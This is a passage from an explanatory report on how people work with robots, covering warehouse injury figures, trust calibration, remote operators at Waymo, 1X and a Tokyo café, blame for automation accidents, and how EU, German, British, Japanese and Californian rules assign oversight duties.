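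| All recordable injuries, US (Strategic Organizing Center) | 2020–2024 | about −10% |
| Injuries with lost time, US (calculated from the coalition's data) | 2020–2024 | −55% |
| Injuries leading to light duty, US (calculated from the coalition's data) | 2020–2024 | +35% |

Amazon measures its progress in reducing injuries from 2019, before the pandemic. The coalition measures it from 2020, the last full year before Amazon set a goal of halving its injury rate. The rate was unusually low in 2020, so later progress looks smaller by comparison. Amazon also emphasises lost-time injuries, which have fallen most. That category excludes injured workers on light duty, who made up about three-quarters of Amazon's recorded American cases in 2024.

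The coalition also reports that Amazon's American warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, against 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon prefers to use official industry averages, but for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, these include Amazon's own sites, which had 79% of the workers. The coalition's comparison avoids this problem, but its members have an interest in the result because they want to organise Amazon's staff.

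None of these figures separates robotic warehouses from conventional ones, so they neither confirm nor refute Burtch and colleagues' findings. OSHA publishes injury reports for individual sites. If Amazon disclosed which robots each site used and when they arrived, researchers could compare injuries at the same warehouse before and after the robots arrived, and could include Amazon's newer robots.

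### Judgement or a leftover task

A designer can examine a job beside a robot by asking why a person does it. The job may need human judgement, as when a remote helper decides whether a torn parcel belongs on the conveyor. Or the designers may have automated the rest of the work and left this task to a person because no machine could do it cheaply. Bainbridge criticised this practice in control rooms.

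One way to measure how much a job relies on the worker's judgment is to watch 100 cycles and count how often the worker makes a decision that changes what happens next. A worker at a robotic picking station takes the item shown on a screen, scans it and puts it in a box. Now and then they notice a damaged item, but in most cycles they contribute only the ability to grip almost any object.

If the person is there for judgement, the robot should wait for them, because a rushed inspector misses defects. If the job is a task left over from automation, the company should either automate it too or design it as manual work, with comfortable reaches, changes of task and a sustainable hourly target. A small buffer of items between robot and worker also helps. At nine seconds an item, a five-item buffer lets the worker pause for 45 seconds without holding up the robots, although it doesn't reduce the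 number of items in a shift.

Automating part of a task still left to workers can improve the rest of it or make it more monotonous. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which handles items stored beyond comfortable reach, should spare workers some bending and stretching. But if they spend the whole shift on the middle shelves at a higher rate, they trade awkward movements for repetitive ones. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites the MIT professor Thomas Kochan, who argues that companies should design the technology and the work together, and recommends involving warehouse workers from the start. Workers can tell designers which movements hurt before the company settles on a layout.

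The same question applies inside a fenced cell. A technician who goes in to find out why an arm keeps missing its target is there to use their judgement, while an operator who goes in ten times a shift to pull out a bent carton is doing a task that the automation left over. In the operator's case, the company should find out what is bending the cartons.

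## Trust, acceptance and privacy

A worker who pulls bent cartons out of a robot's cell ten times a shift soon learns how reliable the robot is. A hotel guest who meets a robot once, at the reception desk, has much less evidence to judge it by, and a pedestrian may have to step around a robot without knowing who operates it.

These people also have different reasons to accept a robot. Workers usually can't opt out, and they do the extra work when the robot gets stuck. Customers and patients mainly want the service to work, and a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. Bystanders get no service and nobody asked for their consent, so Brooks's rule that robots must not take away people's agency matters most for them.

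Acceptance can differ even among workers in one building. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) observed staff in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on postpartum wards made it part of their routine. Staff on medical wards resisted it because they had little tolerance for interruptions, the robot had trouble in busy, cluttered corridors, and they saw more drawbacks than benefits. A hospital that tests a robot on a quiet ward may therefore overestimate how well staff on other wards will accept it.

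### Why more trust is not always better

People have calibrated trust in a robot when they rely on it as much as its abilities justify. Lee and See developed this idea in a 2004 review of research on automation. People waste time checking or avoiding a robot if they trust it too little, and they miss its mistakes if they trust it too much.

Suppose a worker needs five seconds to check each parcel that an arm has sorted. If the arm is right 90% of the time, the worker finds a mistake every 50 seconds on average, so checking is worthwhile when a missorted parcel costs $5. If the arm is right 99.9% of the time, finding a mistake takes 83 minutes on average, and the worker should stop checking. For a robot that delivers medicines, checking may still be worthwhile at 99.9%, because a mistake can harm a patient.

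Robinette and colleagues (2016) found that people can trust a robot too much in an emergency. A robot guided 26 volunteers to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed the task badly. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot's directions, including those who had just seen it fail. Some may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe, so the result probably exaggerates how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire. But before a company tries to make its staff trust a robot more, it should find out whether they already trust it too much, as the Uber monitor in Tempe appears to have done.

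Remote help can also lead workers to trust a robot too much. If a remote helper resolves an arm's exceptions within six seconds, the workers beside it rarely see it fail and may think it more capable than it is until the connection drops. A light or counter that shows when a person has helped would give them a better idea of what the arm can do alone.

### Mistakes and apologies

A robot's mistakes lower people's opinion of it more reliably than they change what people do. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015), 40 people interacted with a home robot that either worked properly or malfunctioned. Participants rated the faulty robot less trustworthy, but the faults had little effect on whether people followed its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a plant pot. Managers who measure trust only with a questionnaire may therefore miss people who rate a robot poorly but still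 do what it suggests.

Researchers have also tested what a robot should say after a mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) found that an apology or a promise to do better could restore trust if it came when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not if it came immediately after the mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made several mistakes. Apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to fully restore its trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective.

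These experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about staff who work with a robot for months. A successful apology can also make calibration worse, because it raises trust without making the robot more reliable. Telling staff what the robot does badly, for example that it can't read expiry dates, would be more useful because they would know when to check.

### Knowing that a person is behind the robot

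*Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (2015) cites seven earlier studies for the claim that people feel more confident with a robot when a person controls it. *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depends on the question asked.

In one study, 36 people each asked a Toyota home robot to fetch a pen three times. Before each attempt, they were told whether the robot was under remote control, autonomous, or a mixture in which it drove by itself but asked an operator for help with grasping. The robot moved in almost the same way each time. It always drove itself, and an operator always marked the pen to pick up, secretly in the "autonomous" version. The versions differed in what the participants believed and whom they talked to in a text chat. Afterwards, the participants ranked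 the three versions.

| Average rank (1 is best, 3 is worst) | Remote control | Mixture | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for the robot | 2.44 | 2.08 | 1.47 |
| Intelligence of the robot | 2.44 | 2.03 | 1.53 |
| Sense of security | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.47 |

Participants liked the robot most when they thought it was working alone, but felt safer when they knew a person was involved. When the robot combined autonomy with remote control, they felt almost as safe as with remote control alone and rated the robot much friendlier.

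The finding on security is less certain than the ranking suggests. The remote-controlled robot scored worst when Yamamoto and colleagues asked people how anxious or relaxed they felt immediately after each session. Thirty-three of the 36 participants were engineering students, and a robot fetching a pen isn't very frightening. The operator also answered participants' messages, so having someone to talk to may have made them feel secure. A remote helper who clicks on a picture and never speaks to the customer wouldn't offer that.

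### Control over the robot

Even if people feel safer with a person in charge, laboratory evidence mostly suggests that they accept a robot more readily when they have less control over it. In a mock manufacturing task, Gombolay and colleagues (2015) found that people preferred to let a robot assign the work, which it did more efficiently than they could. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people steered a robot along a set path with different amounts of help from its software, and they trusted it more when the software did more. With more help, they also followed the path much more accurately, and they trusted the robot less when they struggled, so they may have trusted whatever made the task go well.

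Workers who make every decision for a robot also have more to do, like the nurses in Singapore who had to assign their ward robot each task. They may still want to be able to stop the robot or send it away, which takes no effort on an ordinary day. The experiments did not test that kind of control, and their participants had no job to lose and no production target. A company could test it by giving some teams a say over the robot's route and speed, giving other teams the same robot with fixed settings, and comparing how often each team bypasses the robot.

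### A café that shows its operators

The main attraction of DAWN, a café in Tokyo, is the people who operate its robots. It opened in June 2021 and employs disabled people across Japan to serve customers through robots called OriHime. The largest model is 120 centimetres tall, follows a line on the floor and carries drinks. A small screen on its chest shows the operator's nickname and picture, according to Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections*. The operators, whom the café calls pilots, talk to customers through the robot. J-Stories' *Avatar robots enable the disabled to serve customers remotely* reports that pilots who can move only their eyes or fingertips can use eye-controlled input.

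Customers can still be unsure how to treat a robot when they are shown its operator. Nene, who pilots a robot from her home in Fukuoka, told grape Japan that some customers are not used to talking to a robot, and that she wants them to speak to her as they would to anyone else. She also said the job lets her talk to people from far away, which she had never had the chance to do before.

The robot's maker, Ory Laboratory, first tested the idea in temporary cafés. *Avatar Work* (Takeuchi, Yamazaki and Yoshifuji, 2020) evaluated a two-week trial with ten disabled operators and reported that the work was fulfilling and that the café could adapt the workload to each person. Two of the three researchers had ties to the company. The operators had also sought out the job, so the trial doesn't show how many disabled people would want such work. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *AVATAR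 ROBOT CAFE*, thirty people served customers at a three-week café in October 2019, and some of them found jobs.

The permanent café, DAWN, had 65 disabled employees when *'I am both here and there'* (2023) studied pilots who control several robots in parallel. The idea came from a pilot who tried running two at once and found it enjoyable and useful. For most businesses, fewer people per robot means lower costs. DAWN exists to give people work, so it would gain little from having each pilot control more robots unless the pilots prefer the busier job.

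### A hotel that could not keep up with its robots

The Henn-na Hotel in Nagasaki opened in 2015 with robots as its attraction and people working in the background. Two talking robot dinosaurs staffed the reception desk, but they couldn't copy a passport, so an employee came out from behind a curtain to do it. The robot porter couldn't reach most rooms because it couldn't climb stairs or go outside. Alastair Gale of The Wall Street Journal, who stayed at the hotel, described this in WFAE's *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (2019).

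Gale said the seven employees spent most of their time recharging robots or helping guests when robots failed, and had to work overtime. The hotel had 243 robots, or about 35 per employee even with all seven on duty. In January 2019 he reported that the hotel had withdrawn more than half of them. Hotel Management's *Japan's Henn na Hotel fires half its robot workforce* (2019) likewise reports that the robots had failed to reduce costs or the employees' workload.

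Guests also complained. One told The Wall Street Journal that the assistant in his room woke him every few hours by asking him to repeat his request, according to The Week's *Japanese robot hotel pulls plug on droid staff*. The reception robot warned guests not to ask it difficult questions "because I am a robot", which may have lowered their expectations but didn't get their questions answered.

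Most accounts are based on Gale's reporting, and the hotel has not published how long its staff spent on each robot. Better speech software would solve some of the problems he described, but it would not enable the robot porters to climb stairs. The hotel kept the dinosaur robots, perhaps because guests came to see them and did not much mind whether a robot or a person copied their passports.

### A company operator in the home

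1X's humanoid robot NEO lets a remote operator work inside a private home. NEO "works autonomously by default", according to 1X's website as quoted by NeuroLogica Blog (2025). But Børnich, the chief executive, acknowledged that people would do most of the work remotely at first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

By autumn 2026, 1X was making its NEO robots in California, but it did not expect to deliver any outside the United States before 2027. SMARTmania reports that the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks by itself and is blocked from cooking altogether. In an early press demonstration, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one garment, even with a person steering it the whole time. The remote operators are 1X employees in the United States. Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a headset, which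 avoids involving a stranger but saves them little effort.

1X promises several privacy controls, and each has a gap:

| Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The owner schedules each session and lets the operator in | Guests and other members of the household may not have agreed |
| Rings at the robot's ears change colour during a session | People have to see the rings and know what the colour means |
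| Software blurs people in the picture | The operator can still see letters on the table or dishes in the sink |
| The owner marks rooms the robot may not enter | The robot can't clean those rooms either |
| The owner may refuse to share data for training | The operator still needs a live view to do the chore |

Accounts differ on the fourth control, the ban on entering certain rooms. SMARTmania writes that the robot never enters a forbidden room, whereas Ynetnews' *NEO* describes the ban as applying under remote control. The difference matters to an owner who would let the robot clean a bathroom by itself but does not want an operator to see inside.

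In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, in which the robot works better the more data its owner gives up. Someone who needs help with housework because of age or disability may feel unable to refuse to share data. Børnich also concedes that a security breach is always possible. Blurring protects people from an intruder only if it happens inside the robot, before the video leaves the house. An independent test should therefore check where the blurring happens and whether it fails with mirrors, photographs or partly hidden people.

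The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell NEO openly as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care facilities. That would remove confusion about who does the chores and let customers compare the service with a human cleaner. The privacy problem would remain, because operators would keep seeing into homes for as long as customers used the robot.

### The Senate hearing and the "remote drivers"

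Senator Markey pressed Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, on where the company's remote staff worked at a Senate committee hearing on 4 February 2026, the day after Markey sent his questions to the seven vehicle companies. Peña said that some were in the Philippines, and that they give guidance and do not drive the cars (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

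The first statement spread much further than the second. The Verge reports that many publications and social media accounts took Peña to mean that people overseas were driving the cars. NDTV wrote that the robotaxis can "switch to remote drivers", but explained in the same article that these workers do not steer, brake or accelerate. SFist (2026) later updated its article to clarify that the vehicles stay in control.

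Markey raised objections that did not depend on the mistake, telling the committee that the helpers' information could be out of date, that the connection could be open to cyberattack, and that jobs were moving abroad. A Republican congressman, Buddy Carter, asked the Transportation Department to investigate, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

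Waymo replied in a letter to Markey on 17 February that its agents do not watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request. It said that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent responds, and that the team that handles collisions and talks to the police is entirely in the United States.

The letter corrects the claim about remote driving, but it does not establish whether an agent's location affects safety. An agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, so being in the United States does not prevent such mistakes. Comparing error rates at Waymo's American and Philippine centres on the same types of request would be more informative than either side's argument.

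### Telling people first, or letting them find out

Waymo had disclosed its use of human helpers in a May 2024 blog post, which compared them to the "phone-a-friend" option in a quiz show, as NDTV notes. Many people evidently hadn't read the post and first learned of the helpers from the hearing. A company can therefore disclose a practice and still face the reaction it would get for hiding it.

There are reasons to expect people to lose more trust if they discover later that a person helps a robot than if they are told beforehand. Someone told beforehand only has to revise their opinion of the robot, but someone who finds out later may also revise their opinion of the company and wonder what else it has left out. In a home, they have also lost the chance to keep private what an operator has already seen.

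No published experiment appears to have tested how disclosing a robot's human operators affects trust. The nearest evidence from outside robotics concerns the reverse case, in which a person relies on software. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who admitted using AI in their work lost some of others' trust, but that people exposed by someone else lost more. If robots are similar, a company that discloses its operators loses some trust, while a competitor that stays silent avoids that loss until it is caught. Rules that require every company to disclose would remove the competitor's advantage.

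Disclosure also has to reach people, and a caption may not be enough. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed robot videos to 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Without captions, they judged correctly whether a person was steering the robot in only 52.4% of cases, barely better than guessing. They suspected that a person was steering in 65% of the videos where this was true and 55% of those where it was not.

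Other participants saw captions that stated whether a person was in control and explained how to tell. Their overall accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points. The captions helped most for videos with a human operator, but accuracy on those still rose only to about 71%, so many people must have overlooked or disbelieved the captions.

Nakajima argues that hiding remote control leads people to overestimate robots. Captions disclosing the remote control reduced the share of answers that overrated where a robot could work, but only by 1.6 percentage points, from 43.5%, and the improvement was no longer clearly detectable in later videos without captions. Most overestimation therefore seems to have other causes or to need a stronger remedy than captions. All the genuine videos came from the institute where Nakajima worked. Participants never learned that a video had misled them, so the experiment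 can't show how people respond when they find out.

Yamamoto's fetching task would suit such a test. Researchers could tell one group about the operator at the start, tell another after several sessions, and ask both whether they would use the robot again. They should ask about the robot and the company separately, since finding out about the operator may damage trust in the company more than trust in the robot.

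### The operators' side

Remote operation lets people do physical work that they couldn't otherwise reach because of disability or illness, like DAWN's pilots, or because they live in another country, like the Filipinos who look after Japanese shop robots. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents this arrangement as more efficient and cheaper for the Filipinos' employer, Astro Robotics, than moving them to Japan.

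The operators earn between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot's summary of the Rest of World report. For 60 operators, that comes to $15,000 to $19,000 a month, or roughly $50 to $63 for each of the 300 or so shops. That is a very small part of what a shop costs to run, so a raise would hardly affect the case for the robots. But the workers have little power to demand one, because their recorded interventions help train software meant to replace them.

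Remote operators' hours vary widely. DAWN's pilots work one to four hours at a time, depending on their availability. Waymo's agents typically work nine-hour shifts, some of them overnight. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts three or four days a week. They must leave their desks during breaks and can report fatigue without punishment.

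Companies watch these workers closely. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, logs every interaction with a vehicle, and tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. If each selection is independent, an agent has a 91% chance of being tested at least once a year. Such checks are easier to defend for workers whose answers affect traffic than for workers who pick up dropped cans.

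Waymo also measures its agents on accuracy and response time. An agent who looks at an unclear picture again may answer more accurately but take longer. The company says that agents can log out whenever they are tired and that it reassigns their work automatically. But an agent who knows that response time is measured may hesitate to take a break during a surge of requests.

The two companies also respond differently to mistakes. Waymo immediately withdraws the agent's certification and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. Aurora says it investigates the cause of the error and may change its tools or procedures. Retraining makes sense if the agent did not know the rule, but if the question was ambiguous, as in Austin, the next agent can make the same mistake. Agents who expect to lose their certification also have little reason to report that they nearly gave a wrong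 answer.

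## Who is responsible when a person is in the loop

A person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had the information to recognise the problem, the time to act, the authority to decide, and the means to change what the robot did. If any of these was missing, whoever arranged the work that way shares the responsibility. For example, if an agent misses a problem because the camera the company chose gives a blurred picture, the company is partly responsible. Retraining an agent after a wrong answer likewise makes sense only if the agent could have given the right one.

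People can also give up control they had. The monitor in the Tempe crash chose to look away from the road, so she bears some of the blame even though Uber's arrangements made inattention likely.

Helpers who answer a robot's questions usually have enough time, because the robot waits, but they depend on its software for information. They can't be held responsible for a mistake the robot never asked about. If the picture is clear and a helper clicks on the wrong parcel, the helper is responsible. Responsibility for the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin is harder to assign, because the question had two parts and investigators have not explained what the agent's screen showed.

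A teleoperator controls the robot's movement, as a driver controls a car, but the company decides how much the video lags, what the cameras leave out and how fast the operator may go. If an operator obeys a 10 mph limit and still hits a barrier because the video showed it too late, the company that set the limit shares the blame.

Monitors normally have a stop button and permission to use it, but they often don't have enough time to react. In the corridor example, a person watching six delivery robots in turn could see at most 29% of the dangers soon enough to stop the robot. It isn't fair to hold that person responsible for the other 71%, a figure a manager can calculate before anyone gets hurt.

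A worker beside a robot often knows the most about a problem but has the least authority to fix it. A warehouse picker may know that the pace is hurting people's wrists, but someone else sets the hourly target. Bystanders may have no way to intervene, like the firefighters who could not move driverless cars off their hoses.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people often blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the driver. Elish writes that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

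One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level around the reactor core, so operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators knew that something was wrong, but Elish argues that they didn't have enough information or authority to correct it. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the chain of failures, and had kept the reactor running.

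In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model.

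Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients' pain, and that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already identified the maker as responsible. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after accidents that get immediate publicity. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, long before investigators had described the software's failures.

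Her cases show how this kind of blame arises, but a few well-known accidents can't show how common it is. She also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The public rarely sees remote helpers, which may keep them out of the news, but their employers have a record of exactly what each helper clicked.

### An operator with nothing to decide

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated how much an operator in an Israeli cheese factory contributed to the decision to flush a milk tank with detergent. A sensor reports when one of the 30 tanks is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. The sensors give about 144 correct alerts a day, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time.

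Operators estimated that they could tell from memory, nine times out of ten, whether a tank was empty. But false alerts are so rare that even an alert the operator doubts is correct 99.775% of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, so the expected loss from acting on an alert the operator doubts is about 11 shekels. Walking over to check delays production, at an expected cost of about 748 shekels, so the operator should always act on the alert by pressing the button.

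The researchers measure a person's responsibility as

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's action and Y is what the automation indicates. H(X) measures how uncertain the action is, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain it remains once the indication is known. The result is zero for an operator who always follows the alerts, because that operator adds nothing to them.

Douer and colleagues then asked five employees about an imaginary case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The other four, the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker, thought he had acted wrongly and held him largely or fully responsible. In another version, the operator checked an alert that turned out to be correct, and the delay cost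 750 shekels. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the delay, so an operator in this job can be blamed both for obeying an alert and for questioning one.

The supervisor reasonably pointed out that the operator could have called him. The calculation compares only flushing the tank with walking over to it, and a phone call that costs less than 11 shekels would be worthwhile whenever the operator doubts an alert. The formula also measures influence, not fault, so a helper who ignored the robot and answered at random would get the maximum score of one. Five employees are too few to generalise from, as the researchers acknowledge. But a remote helper who approves thousands of good suggestions in a row is in much the same position as the dairy operator. Before blaming the helper for missing a rare bad suggestion, a company should check whether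 the helper had any way to recognise it.

### Can required oversight do harm?

Lawmakers often respond to unreliable software by requiring a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement.

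Green argues that most evidence contradicts the assumption behind these policies. People defer to software when it is wrong and override it when it is right, and neither training nor explanations reliably prevent this. The requirement can make matters worse by reassuring the public about flawed software and shifting responsibility from the officials who chose it to the employees who use it.

His example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the police investigators, and so did the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but their superiors had given them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

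Similarly, a company might deploy a delivery robot in a hospital even though it can't detect glass doors, reasoning that a person will monitor it, and then blame that person for the first collision.

The best reply to Green is that a named, trained person with real power to intervene can prevent harm. In the tunnel study, the robot worked better with help from experts and people of intermediate experience. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. Stopping a robot can also be easier than judging a prediction. A worker who sees a robot arm about to crush a colleague doesn't need to understand its software, and an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a little time. When a person is named, anyone who is injured also has someone who must explain what happened. An explanation is harder to get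 from a company that says only that its system failed.

A company should test whether the person in the loop can do the job before relying on them. Green proposes a similar rule that would require governments to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A robot company could stage 50 harmless failures at random times and count how many the person catches. If the person catches only 30, the company shouldn't rely on that person to catch dangerous failures.

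### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other supposed to step in after an error. Participants rated how much each was to blame and, in some of the studies, how much each had caused the death, using 100-point scales.

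When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants mainly blamed the one that made it. When the one driving made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the person more than the machine.

| Study | Participants in the comparison | Extra points of blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1: short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: short descriptions | 382 | 17.5 |
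| 3: a choice between killing one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: realistic articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Participants also blamed the machine less when a person was involved. In the first study, a machine that drove badly received a blame score of 68 when a second machine failed to correct it, but 57.2 when a person failed to correct it. Awad and colleagues worry that juries might therefore put too little pressure on car makers to improve their designs. The result went in the same direction in all five studies, but in the sample that best represents American jurors, the person received only 2.6 extra points of blame, so the effect on a real verdict could be small.

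People may also blame a driver they know was unable to help. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people each read one of five stories, 50 per story. In every story, a car that had driven itself for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, the driver failed, and the car crashed. The stories differed in whether the driver had been attentive, distracted for a few seconds, or distracted for longer. Some distracted drivers had chosen to use the car's screen, while others had let their minds wander.

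Readers understood that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones. A lower rating of the driver's ability did not reduce the blame, and whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. In the researchers' model, the car received about 65 points less blame than the driver, and its maker about 56 points less. In terms of the four-part test, readers noticed that the driver lacked information and time but did not count this in the driver's favour.

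A study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University reached the opposite conclusion, that people blame the automation and its maker more than the driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle’s automated system more than its driver*. The study also concerned cars that a driver supervises, so the disagreement might come from the samples or the wording of the stories, but not from a difference in the driver's role.

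In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied people and machines that acted independently, with neither supervising the other. In the first two of their three studies, which had 628 participants altogether, rule-breakers got more blame than rule-followers, and it made no difference whether they were human or machine. A duty to supervise may therefore be part of why the person gets blamed in other experiments.

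People blame a robot more for a workplace accident when they think it is autonomous, according to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019). One of the researchers asks whether employers might prefer robots that people regard as tools, because that would make it easier to hold an employee accountable. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, describes another bias, in which people credit more people for a success than they blame for a failure.

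None of these experiments tested a remote helper who answers a question from a robot. Researchers could describe the same accident to people with either a clear or a blurred picture on the helper's screen. If people blamed the helper at least as much when the picture was blurred, companies would have more reason to protect their helpers from public anger.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers have divided responsibility in several ways. In the EU, Article 14 of the Artificial Intelligence Act covers human oversight, and the Machinery Regulation covers the supervision of autonomous mobile machines. Germany, Britain and California have rules for driverless cars, and Japan has rules for small, remotely operated delivery robots.

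| Rules | Who must be available | What they must be able to do | Who pays or faces penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A competent, trained person with authority, chosen by the company using the system | Understand its limits, override it and stop it | The provider or the company using it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A supervisor, who need not watch all the time | Receive alerts, stop or restart the machine, or send it to a safe position | Mainly the manufacturer, with penalties set by each country |
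| Germany | A technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres and switch off automated driving | The vehicle's keeper, whose insurance must also cover the supervisor |
| Britain | A person in the car who can take over, or a licensed company that oversees it | Take over when the car asks, or deal with problems remotely | The insurer pays victims first; regulators can penalise the companies |
| Japan | A remote operator | Control the robot, which may go no faster than 6 km/h and must give way to pedestrians | The company that uses the robot |
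| California | Remote staff | Talk to emergency crews through a device in the car | The manufacturer, which receives the notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law |

The two EU laws will take longer to affect robots. An amendment moved the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A parcel arm whose software only chooses what to pick is unlikely to count as high-risk. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will bar autonomous mobile machines from operating when a required supervisory function is inactive, so a warehouse may have to stop its driverless trucks if the supervisor's connection fails.

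Germany's rules come closest to the four-part test because they don't rely on the supervisor to react quickly. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues explain in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) that the supervisor's interventions must not be time-critical. The car has to reach a safe stop by itself, and the supervisor gets involved only when the car requests support. Supervisors in Germany need an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, whereas Plus One's crew chiefs need no degree.

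In one study, 34 qualified people tried a prototype workstation. One task was to decide whether a car could continue after stopping for a puddle that reflected nearby buildings. Participants resolved such cases quickly, even while doing a memory task. But the study had no comparison group without technical training, so it can't show whether a technical degree helps. Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis.

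Britain protects the person in the car most explicitly. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. They become responsible again if they ignore a request to take over and the time allowed runs out. Senior managers can be prosecuted if their company withholds safety information. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

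California has made driverless car companies easier to cite and to reach. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass on the instruction within two minutes. Such an instruction could have helped during the San Francisco power cut, although a car that is already stuck may be unable to leave.

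Outsiders may still struggle to get a company penalised. Unions that represent Uber and Lyft drivers have asked California's utilities regulator to punish Waymo, alleging that it routinely carries children without an adult. At a hearing on 30 June 2026, a judge pointed out that the regulator's own enforcement division normally assigns penalties, and the unions' lawyer could not immediately cite a similar complaint that had led to one, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2026).

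### How contracts divide the work

A single picking arm can involve four companies. The maker supplies the robot and states what it can safely do. An integrator installs it with a gripper, conveyor and safeguards, and assesses the risks of the whole installation. A remote-help provider responds when the robot signals for help. The site owner keeps the floor clear, trains staff and sends someone when something needs repair.

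*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) uses a robot that breaks a vase to show how responsibility can shift. If the instructions allow the robot only in rooms without fragile goods, the owner may be at fault for using it elsewhere. If the maker sold it for rooms with vases, the robot should have been able to detect them. The supplier of one component, or the integrator who combined several, may also be at fault. If an attacker took over the robot and nobody can find them, the maker may still have to answer for poor security.

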